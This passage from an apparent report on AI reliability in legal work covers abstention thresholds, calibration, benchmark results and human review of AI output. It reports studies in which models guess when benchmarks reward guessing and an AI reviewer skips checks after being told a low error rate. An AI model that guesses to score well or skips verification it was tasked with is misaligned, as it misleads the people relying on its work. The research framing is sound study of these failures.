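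The researchers had chosen another task in advance because GPT-4 handled it badly, although it looked like ordinary consulting. The consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Details in the interviews changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right. Those with GPT-4 were again faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between tasks GPT-4 handled well and tasks it handled badly a "jagged technological frontier".

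The obvious explanation is that the consultants trusted GPT-4 too much to check its answer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) agrees that the results fit this, but notes that people might also check less because little is at stake in an experiment. He suggests separating the two explanations by telling participants how often the model is wrong on the task, or by varying the stakes. Either way, the consultants had no warning that one task suited the model and the other did not.

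Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, and today's systems might well solve the brand problem, but their abilities are still uneven. In Drozdov and colleagues' test, the thirteen models' average pass rate was 44.2% on health law questions and only 14.9% on family law questions. The pass rate was also lower on questions that required models to reconcile several authorities or resolve a conflict between them, at 20.4% against 29.9% for other questions. A lawyer who has had good answers about hospital regulation could reasonably expect the same about child custody, and the chat window would not show that those answers are less likely to be right.

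How hard a system appears to work is also a poor guide to its reliability, and a user who judges by it might well trust the wrong system. In the same test, Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 turns per question and passed on 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 took about 12 turns and had the highest pass rate.

People can also leave the tested task by describing their problem badly. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks measure the best case, because lawyers have already selected and ordered the relevant facts. People without a lawyer may leave out a crucial date or bury it in a long story. A careful system would ask for what is missing, but in one study the paper cites, models silently assumed the missing information 41.1% of the time. A good score on tidy questions is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would serve a tenant who does not know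 which facts matter.

### When the law changes

An answer that was correct when a tool was tested can become wrong when the law changes. Before India's Specific Relief (Amendment) Act of 2018, for example, judges had discretion over whether to order specific performance, which requires someone to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. Under the Act, they must order it, with some exceptions.

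In early 2026, John, Singh and Panachakel gave 60 contract problems to the public versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, 2026). They removed names and dates that might have identified the original cases. Each system had to give a verdict, the statute behind it, and its confidence from 1 to 10. The last ten problems concerned specific performance and the 2018 changes.

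ChatGPT got 53 of the 60 right, Perplexity 46 and Meta AI 41. On the last ten they got seven, six and five. John and colleagues also counted high-confidence errors, meaning wrong verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 9. These made up 6.7% of all answers for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. All 19 of Meta AI's errors were high-confidence, so its users could not use the confidence scores to find them.

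In one problem, a buyer hired someone else to complete a transaction without first giving the seller written notice. Perplexity invented a seven-day period for the seller to put things right, when the amended Act requires at least 30 days' notice. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, so access to current sources did not prevent the error. In another problem, Meta AI treated a 2022 Supreme Court ruling as settling how the Act applies to older contracts, with a confidence of 10, although the court had recalled that ruling in 2024.

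The Act was several years old by the time of the test, so ignorance of it is an unlikely explanation. John and colleagues suspect that the models had seen so many older judgments that these outweighed the new rule, but they could not look inside the systems to check. Ten problems are also too few to measure the effect well. ChatGPT got seven of them right, only one fewer than on the ten damages problems. Telling each system to answer as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict may also have raised the confidence scores.

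Drozdov and colleagues' results are more reassuring on this point. Questions that depended on whether a rule was still good law had a pass rate of 28.7%, close to the average for all questions. The models could search case law, and questions on changeable law specified the date the answer should apply to. Most people who ask a chatbot a legal question provide neither a case-law search nor a date, so they may be more exposed to outdated law. The maker of a restricted tool can provide both, but must also rerun the relevant tests whenever the law changes.

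### When providers widen the scope

The company behind a chatbot can also change which tasks the chatbot will attempt. This is a particular problem in law, because most American states let only licensed lawyers give legal advice. Anyone may explain the law in general terms, but applying it to a specific person's situation without a licence is usually the unauthorised practice of law. States draw the line differently, and penalties can include fines and jail. The rules aim to protect people from incompetent advisers, who have no duty of confidentiality and whom clients usually can't sue for malpractice.

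*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested how often chatbots cross this line. Its benchmark, UPLBench, draws on 65 court decisions about unlicensed legal help in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. For each case, the researchers wrote a first-person account of the client's problem and three requests for help that the court had reserved for lawyers, such as drafting a document. They ran these conversations on 23 models from 2023 to 2026 and had another language model classify the 26,910 responses.

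The classifier marked 58.4% of the responses as legal advice reserved for lawyers. The share ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models tended to give more such advice. The exact percentages are uncertain because the classifier agreed with the researchers' labels less often than the researchers agreed with each other.

The increase seems to be partly due to company policy. In its 2023 principles for its Claude models, Anthropic told them to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, it compares Claude to a "brilliant friend" with the knowledge of a doctor, lawyer and financial adviser. Claude Fable 5, released after the change, gave reserved advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, released before it. But Fable 5 was also Anthropic's top paid model and Haiku 4.5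 its free one, so the gap may be partly due to a difference in ability.

The 58.4% measures scope, not accuracy, since a chatbot can give excellent advice and still exceed its scope. To judge quality, Escher and colleagues asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each, and the attorneys found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. The chatbots often failed to ask for facts that a lawyer would need, or answered the literal question without finding out what the person wanted. For example, when homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested options such as bankruptcy. One attorney said that the first step was to understand the homeowner's finances, because selling the house privately might be better. Forty conversations are a small sample, and lawyers have a stake in whether people need lawyers, but other reviewers could check whether the chatbots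 failed to ask for necessary facts.

Courts have not settled whether software can practise law. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. In 1999 a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and other documents, practised law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a disclaimer.

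Those who want chatbots to give legal advice point out that many people have no other help. Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence* that low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Lou and Shin report that about three quarters of civil cases in state courts involve at least one party without a lawyer. A chatbot that refuses to advise a tenant facing eviction avoids making a mistake, but the tenant still has to answer the claim. The licensing rule also protects lawyers from competition. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers file more of the complaints than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few cases of serious harm in a year.

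AI advice can also be very good. In a Stanford Law School study, sixteen professors answered 40 contract law questions and then judged answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). They also flagged AI answers as misleading or harmful far less often than professors' answers (Scottish Legal News, *Invitation to cheat*). But contract law questions for a professor are much more clearly defined than most people's legal problems. When Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems, the models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local services (EconoTimes, *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*).

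The case for access is strong, but access does not require a chatbot that advises on everything. A tool can be open to everyone and still have a narrow task, as Garfield does with small debts. Even Escher and colleagues, who want the authorities to act against chatbots that give legal advice, see promise in tools for clearing criminal records, where the goal and the procedure are simple. Family law and immigration are harder to narrow, and people with those problems may be better off with a general chatbot than with nothing, though no one seems to have tested this directly.

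### When agents join tested steps

An agent can leave the tested task even if its makers have tested each step. For example, an agent might find the relevant law, draft a letter and send it. A test of the drafting step would normally supply the correct law. In use, that step receives whatever the search found, so the agent may write a clear letter that faithfully follows an overturned case. Similarly, a wrong drug in a medical scribe's note could pass into a referral letter that another system drafts.

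Small error rates also add up over an agent's steps, as they do over the nine documents in a defended Garfield claim. The overall rate could be lower than the separate rates suggest if later steps catch earlier mistakes, or higher if a bad result makes the next step harder. The makers can't work out the overall rate from separate tests of each step, so they have to test the whole sequence.

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests AI agents on whole pieces of work like those law firms do. It has more than 1,200 tasks and about 75,000 marking criteria, or roughly 60 per task, and an agent must meet all of a task's criteria to complete it. Baruo (2026) reports in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* that leading models completed less than 10% of the tasks in May 2026. An agent can fail most tasks even when most of its work is good. If it had a 96% chance of meeting each of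 60 criteria, independently, it would complete fewer than 9% of the tasks. But a lawyer would still have to find the two or three faults in a typical task.

Makers cannot test every sequence of steps if the agent chooses its own. With five tools available at each of ten steps, there are almost ten million possible sequences. Makers can fix the order, or have ordinary program code decide which step may follow which, as Garfield does. That leaves far fewer sequences to test, but the agent can no longer adapt its plan to an unusual case.

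## Systems that decline to answer and pass the question to a person

Even a tool with a narrow, well-tested task will receive cases it cannot handle. Its makers can let it decline those cases and send them to a person, which researchers call abstention. This combines restricted scope with human review, because the system answers the questions it is likely to get right and reviewers spend their time on the rest.

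To decide which questions to pass on, the system gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. It sends out answers that score above a threshold and passes the other questions to a reviewer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher threshold reduces coverage, but it should also reduce the error rate as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

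Suppose a tool would get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. With a threshold, it answers 700 and gets 35 of those wrong, so its coverage is 70% and its error rate is 5%. A reviewer takes the other 300, which are harder than average, and gets 30 wrong. Total errors fall from 200 to 65, but more than half of the remaining errors are in answers that no one checked.

### Where to set the threshold

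The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates it in modern terms. Suppose that sending a question to a person always costs 1, a wrong answer costs k, and a right answer costs nothing. If the system has a chance p of being right, answering costs k(1 − p) on average. It should therefore answer only when

k(1 − p) < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/k

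If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a review, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. At a confidence of 0.95, answering costs half as much as a review on average. At 0.8 it costs twice as much, so the question should go to a person. If a wrong answer costs a hundred times as much as a review, the threshold rises to 0.99.

The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability e, the expected loss from a review is 1 + ke, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/k − e. If k is 10 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the system should answer whenever its confidence is above 0.85.

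Choosing k is harder than doing the algebra. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool, rather than the vendor, should choose it. That seems right, since a wrong citation in an appeal can lead to sanctions, while one in a rough internal memo may waste an hour.

### When confidence scores mislead

Chow's rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a system can only estimate it. A system is well calibrated if its estimates match the true probabilities, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right. An overconfident system might report 0.95 on answers that are right only 70% of the time. If an error costs 10 times as much as a review (k = 10), it will answer under the rule, at an average cost of 3, when a review would have cost 1. An underconfident system sends reviewers many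 answers that were already right.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A legal tool could, for example, use a higher confidence threshold for family law than for health law if tests showed that its confidence estimates were too high on family law.

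Calibration matters especially for decision models, a new kind of AI model built on language models. A decision model returns a probability for each option on a list the user supplies, instead of writing text. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and by October a community index listed more than 170. Decision models suit closed questions, such as whether a case supports a statement, and cost very little to run.

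Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found an error of 6.8% for Jev and much larger errors for some other systems. Probabilities read directly from Google's general model Gemma averaged 0.98, but only 79% of its answers were right, so a confidence threshold would rarely send its errors to a person. The decision model Vega-27B was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.51 and 78% of its answers right.

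Jev also did well in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), which covered 37 datasets and found its probabilities well calibrated on many short, well-defined decisions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited seven decision models and found that the separate "confidence" score they return is only the top probability on a different scale, so it adds no information. Users can easily misread this score, because a 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance of being right. On some models, asking several questions in one request also changed the answers, so a firm should check calibration with the exact request format it will use.

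The list of options can also mislead, because the probabilities always add up to 1, even when the model has no basis for choosing among the options. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) estimated the missing "I don't know" share of probability and added it back. Jev's median score for matching the true probabilities then rose from 0.771 to 0.978.

Good calibration is also not enough to make a threshold useful. A tool that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but a lawyer can't use its scores to decide which answers to check.

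### What models do when the right case is missing

Demir tested abstention on the 5,314 test questions in CaseHOLD, a larger dataset built from American court opinions. Each question gives a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the holding (what the earlier court decided) blanked out. The model must choose the right holding from five similar ones. In the main experiment, Demir added a sixth option, "none of the holdings is right". In 1,670 questions, Demir made this the correct answer by replacing the true holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

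Four decision models and six ordinary generative models took the test:

| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original questions | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% |
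| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where none was correct. In one example, all six chose the same replacement holding, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none". Adding a "none of these" option to a list of fixed answers is therefore not enough, because models often fail to pick it when it is correct.

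Jev was the most cautious of the ten systems, but it abstained on about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. A system's accuracy did not reliably indicate how cautious it was. Perplexity's pplx-decider matched Gemini's accuracy on the original questions at about 1/55 of the cost, but was much more likely to choose a holding when none was right.

A user can change how often a decision model abstains by setting a threshold on its probability for "none". When the threshold was set so that pplx-decider wrongly abstained as rarely as Gemini, it recognised 57.7% of the questions with no correct holding, compared with Gemini's 62.2%. But both pplx-decider and d1-ultra beat the other five generative models in the same kind of comparison.

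The generative models were mostly small, cheap ones, and Demir ran those that could reason at the lowest reasoning setting above none. Larger models might well abstain more reliably. More reasoning may not help, though, since Lou and Shin cite research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. The test also covers only one way for authority to be missing, whereas a lawyer may find a case that a higher court has overruled or one from the wrong state.

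Medical tests found the same weakness. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models, including Jev and several larger generative ones. One test replaced the correct diagnosis or decision with "none of the above". Most of the models had trouble recognising that the right answer was gone, including some of the most accurate and consistent ones. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested models on questions about statutes, GPT-4o recognised missing evidence in 72.1% of cases and Qwen3-32B in 54.4%.

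Asking a generative model how sure it is is of limited help. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence. When none of the holdings was right, the model still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91, just above Chow's threshold for a k of 10. Rejecting answers with confidence below 0.90 still removed many of the errors, but finding a cut-off that works requires a set of questions with known answers.

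### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also combined the two kinds of model. Under the simplest rule, the system accepts a generative model's answer only if a decision model chooses the same option, and sends everything else to a person. Gemini alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% of the questions. Requiring pplx-decider to choose the same option reduced this to 9.4% and added only about 1% to the computing cost. The share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The rule therefore added slightly more than one unnecessary review for each wrong citation it prevented, which most lawyers would probably accept.

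These figures leave out some of the reviewer's work. Demir scores each method as

k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

and a review counts as unnecessary only if the right holding was among the options. Chow's rule charges for every review. The difference hardly affects the threshold when k is 10. If q is the probability that none of the holdings is right, a referral costs 1 − q on average under Demir's scoring, so the system should answer when p > 1 − (1 − q)/k. That puts the threshold between 0.9 and about 0.91. When both errors cost the same, the two rules differ much more. Chow's rule then says always to answer, while under Demir's scoring the system should abstain whenever "none" is more likely than the best holding.

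The difference matters more for staffing. About 31% of the questions had no correct holding, and the agreement rule gave a wrong citation on at most 9.4% of all questions. So at least 22% ended without a citation, in addition to the 12.7% that Demir counts as reviews. A lawyer would have to look into more than a third of all the questions.

Agreement between two models can't catch an error that both make. About half of Gemini's wrong citations survived the check because pplx-decider chose the same wrong holding. The two would have coincided less often if their errors were independent, but a similarly worded holding can mislead both. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found the same limit when it reordered the options and took a vote across the model's answers. Voting corrected few errors and left unanimous ones undetected.

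Firms that cannot send client documents to an outside service could run a similar check on their own computers. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run locally, to imitate Jev's probabilities. The training made it well calibrated but not especially reliable. Its calibration error fell from 0.504 to 0.025 after about 90 minutes, but it still chose a holding in 31.2% of the questions that had none, much like Jev.

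### Sending uncertain documents to lawyers

Abstention is also useful for reviewing documents before trial. In American lawsuits, each side must give relevant documents to the other but can withhold privileged ones, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Disclosing a privileged document by mistake can waive the privilege. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) simulated this review with 5,000 artificial documents that two attorneys had labelled.

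An agent based on GPT-4o classified the documents. To estimate its uncertainty, Sinha and colleagues had it classify each document ten times and measured how much the answers varied. If they varied too much, the document went to a lawyer. The table shows how many privileged documents the system would have disclosed as the rule became stricter:

| Documents sent to lawyers | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for disclosure |
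|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| 12.4% | 5.1% |
| 23.7% | 3.2% |
| 47.9% | 1.7% |
| All | 0.4% |

Sending 23.7% of the documents to lawyers cut the risk by 61%, but reviewing the next 24% reduced it by only 1.5 percentage points. One would expect this if the agent was most uncertain about the documents it was most likely to get wrong.

Sinha and colleagues estimate that this would save 76% of attorney hours compared with full manual review, at comparable risk. But the remaining risk of 3.2% is eight times the 0.4% for manual review. They also overstate the time saved by assuming that the referred documents take no longer than average to review, although these are likely to be the difficult ones.

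The system had other protections, including a check on the agent's plan and a program that blocked forbidden actions. Sinha and colleagues did not test these separately, so the referrals may not account for all of the 61%. Risk fell steadily as the threshold tightened, which is better evidence that the referrals helped.

Artificial documents let researchers compare thresholds against known labels without exposing real clients' secrets. Tests on them can show that a method works in principle and roughly how its benefits and drawbacks trade off, but not how many privileged documents it would disclose in a real case, with coded language, odd attachments and email chains involving several companies. Sinha and colleagues also do not report how often the two attorneys agreed on the labels. If they often disagreed, some of the measured errors may be differences of opinion.

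### Why models guess

Developers could train models to abstain more often, but Kalai and colleagues argued that the usual tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, examined ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

The effect shows up in two OpenAI models tested on 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini was then told in the *Nature* experiment that it would get no credit for abstaining, it stopped declining almost entirely. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, but its error rate rose to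 76.7%.

One remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −L, the model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). This is Chow's threshold with k equal to L + 1. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9.

The experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under such rules. The models abstained more as the penalties rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models may do better, and the questions were hard, but a lawyer should not assume that a warning in the prompt will make a model cautious enough.

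All four models made fewer errors when they answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers conflicted. On the ordinary test, this also lowered their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who wants to top an accuracy ranking therefore has a reason to leave the safeguard out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score, even with a penalty of only 1.

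Later training can reward guessing as well. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers, to teach a language model which ones to prefer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models did little better than chance at choosing answers that stuck to the sources provided. To improve them, the researchers took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and sometimes removed the passage containing the answer. In those cases, they trained the models to prefer a response stating that the evidence was insufficient.

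The best version improved by up to 25.6 percentage points on the legal test. Models trained mainly on Victorian law also scored 16.2 points higher on questions about American housing statutes, so learning to check for evidence in one legal system seems to help in another. These results are encouraging, but they measure only how well a model judges answers. Developers would still have to train a legal assistant with the improved reward models and test whether it abstains when it should.

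They would also have to check what the system writes when it abstains. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) allowed four models to leave out citations to Taiwanese statutes when they were unsure. Three of them almost stopped naming exact articles, but 85.7% of their answers that named no article still appealed vaguely to the law, with phrases such as "under the Civil Code". A reader can catch a wrong article number by looking it up, but has much less to check in a vague reference.

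### Confident errors and too many referrals

A threshold sends a reviewer only the errors that the system makes with low confidence. If Sinha and colleagues' agent gave the same wrong label all ten times, its measured uncertainty would be zero and no lawyer would see the document. Meta AI's outdated answers about Indian contract law, which came with near-total confidence, would also pass almost any threshold. Lowering coverage further mostly sends reviewers more questions on which the system has some measured uncertainty, and it reaches these errors only when a person reviews nearly everything. The only other way to find them is to check some of the high-confidence answers.

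A cautious system can also refer more questions than reviewers can handle. With k set at 10, the best method for most of the model pairs Demir tested sent more than half of the questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. If a firm had 1,000 citations to check each week and the system referred half of them, reviewing those at five minutes each would take almost 42 hours, more than a normal working week for one person. Reviewers who fall behind may start approving items after a glance, which would lower their detection rate.

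Chow's rule doesn't account for this, because it gives every review the same cost, whether it is the first of the day or the eightieth. A firm with a fixed number of reviewers has to set the threshold so that the system refers only as many questions as they can check properly. If that threshold lets through too many errors, the firm needs more reviewers, a better system, or a narrower task.

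## How much to check, and what slips through

How many reviewers a firm needs depends on how many errors it can tolerate. If a fraction q of the items in a document are wrong and a reviewer catches a fraction d of those errors, then a fraction q(1 − d) of the items are wrong and go uncaught. Even when this fraction is small, the errors add up in a long document. Adding a second reviewer usually helps less than multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates would suggest.

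### One reviewer or two

Suppose an AI tool drafts a brief with 30 citations, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. That is a realistic rate. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write legal documents, 6.57% of its citations led either to no case or to a different case from the one named. If the errors are independent, the chance that the brief contains at least one is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. Review reduces it as follows:

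| Review | Citations still wrong | Chance that the brief contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 79% |
| One reviewer, who catches 90% | 0.5% | 14% |
| A second, independent reviewer, who also catches 90% | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| A second reviewer who trusts the first and catches 20% of what remains | 0.4% | 11% |

If a reviewer catches 90% of errors, about one brief in seven still goes out with a wrong citation. To reduce that to one in a hundred, a single reviewer would have to catch 99.3%. Adding a second reviewer would raise the combined rate to 99%, but only if the second also catches 90% of the errors the first one missed.

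That is unlikely even if the two reviewers never speak, because the first has already removed most of the easy errors. In the earlier batch of 100 errors, the reviewer caught 84% but missed 4 invented cases and 12 unsupported citations. A second reviewer with identical abilities would catch 95% of those invented cases but only 40% of the unsupported citations, or about 54% of the 16 remaining errors. Around seven errors would escape, whereas multiplying the overall miss rates gives two or three.

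Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for this. If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ √(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, only 0.5% of errors get past both checkers if the misses are independent. Up to 5% do if the better checker misses only errors that the other one misses too. In the batch above, the correlation is about 0.36.

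Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check a drug before giving it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but rarely did it independently. Usually one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check. These double-checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a single nurse's check, and double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes.

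In a randomised simulation trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), both nurses checked separately. This took about five minutes longer per set of medications and improved error detection among experienced nurses but not those early in their careers. According to the trial's conclusions, another risk is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when someone else shares the task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, add that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. LoDuca's trust in Schwartz in *Mata* looks similar. A law firm could avoid some of this by giving the second reviewer a clean draft, without the first reviewer's marks or signature.

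### When more checking stops paying

Reviewers also have to decide how long to spend on each draft. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief, which takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, leaving both errors in. The second analyst is faster, but the comparison should also include the time someone will later spend dealing with those errors.

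Lijo treats checking as a search, using mathematics that the US Navy developed to plan searches at sea. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each extra minute adds less than the one before.

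An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs c minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average:

q · exp(−V/κ) · (c − R)/κ > 1

The first two factors give the chance that the draft still contains an undetected error. Before any checking, V is 0 and the condition becomes q > κ/(c − R). Below that error rate, checking does not pay at all. Above it, the best checking time is

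V = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10, and an escaped error costs 600, or ten hours. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error. A calibrated reviewer knows this, while an over-trusting one thinks the rate is 1%. The formulas give these averages per draft:

| | Calibrated reviewer | Over-trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
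| Checking time | 12.3 min | 0.8 min |
| Chance of catching an error that is there | 92% | 15% |
| Repair time | 0.9 min | 0.2 min |
| Drafts that go out with an error | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| Later cost of escaped errors | 5.1 min | 50.8 min |
| Total | 18.3 min | 51.8 min |

The over-trusting reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft but adds 33.5 minutes to everyone's combined time. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor of ten would waste only about 7 minutes. A reviewer without a good estimate of the error rate should therefore lean towards overestimating it.

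### Why a better model may not mean fewer escaped errors

If the developer cuts the model's error rate from 10% to 2%, the calibrated reviewer checks each draft for 4.3 minutes instead of 12.3 and catches 58% of errors instead of 92%, so the same 0.85% of drafts go out with an error as before. The reviewer stops when the chance of a remaining error is too low to justify another minute of checking, and that threshold depends only on κ, c and R. Drafts from the better model start closer to the threshold, so the reviewer reaches it sooner.

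Quality improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%. Below that threshold, the reviewer stops checking, so a model that is wrong 0.5% of the time leaves an error in 0.5% of the drafts that go out. By the 3/k rule, a firm would need 352 drafts with no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold.

Making errors easier to find does reduce the number that escape. If links to the exact source passages halve κ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time at a 10% error rate falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and the escaped share also halves, to 0.42%. A vendor that adds such links may therefore improve filed work more than one that makes its model slightly more accurate.

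The calculation counts all ten hours lost to a missed error, but much of that loss may fall on the client, the opponent or the court. If a reviewer counts only one hour of personal trouble, the threshold rises to 5/50, or 10%, and even a model that is wrong in one draft out of ten no longer seems worth checking. A lawyer who barely reads a draft may therefore have judged its accuracy correctly but expect the loss from a mistake to fall on others.

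These results rest on five assumptions:

- A draft contains at most one error that matters. A brief with 30 citations can easily contain several.
- Detection follows the exponential curve. This suits a search in which the reviewer has no better idea of where to look as time passes, but it also implies that a long enough look will find anything.
- Repairs do not introduce new errors.
- The reviewer chooses the checking time that minimises the total expected cost, including costs that fall on other people.
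- The reviewer fixes the checking time in advance and does not stop after finding an error.

Lijo also leaves out false alarms. He tested some of these assumptions by changing them. With other detection curves, the formula for checking time failed and the escaped share was no longer constant. If the reviewer stopped at the first error found, 0.60% of drafts still had an error when the original rate was 30%, and 0.84% did when it was 2%, so slightly more drafts with errors got through with the better model. But an over-trusting reviewer was never slower and never let fewer errors through, whatever the curve. That result is much safer to rely on than any specific estimate of checking time.

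### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo then tested two predictions: that reviewers check more when they expect more errors, and that over-trust makes them faster and worse. The reviewers were copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' accounts. Each brief had at most one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes of lost time and each escaped error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

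When the reviewer had the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of the reviews had no lookups. At 5%, just over half covered every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. The model seems to have calculated whether a full check was worthwhile and ignored partial checks, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

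In the over-trust test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer then made about seven fewer lookups per brief than when it knew the true rate, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. Based on the times given in the prompt, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later trouble. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error, so the whole effect came from lookups it didn't make.

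Lijo told some of the reviewers to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, but the warning barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model labeled the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. A firm that uses an AI reviewer would probably do better to leave the vendor's accuracy claims out of the prompt.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It used one model, which acted on costs stated in its prompt, and a tired associate isn't given such costs. A full check caught every planted error because the task had only nine lines to check, whereas in legal research there is always another case to read.

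### Whether checking cancels the time saved

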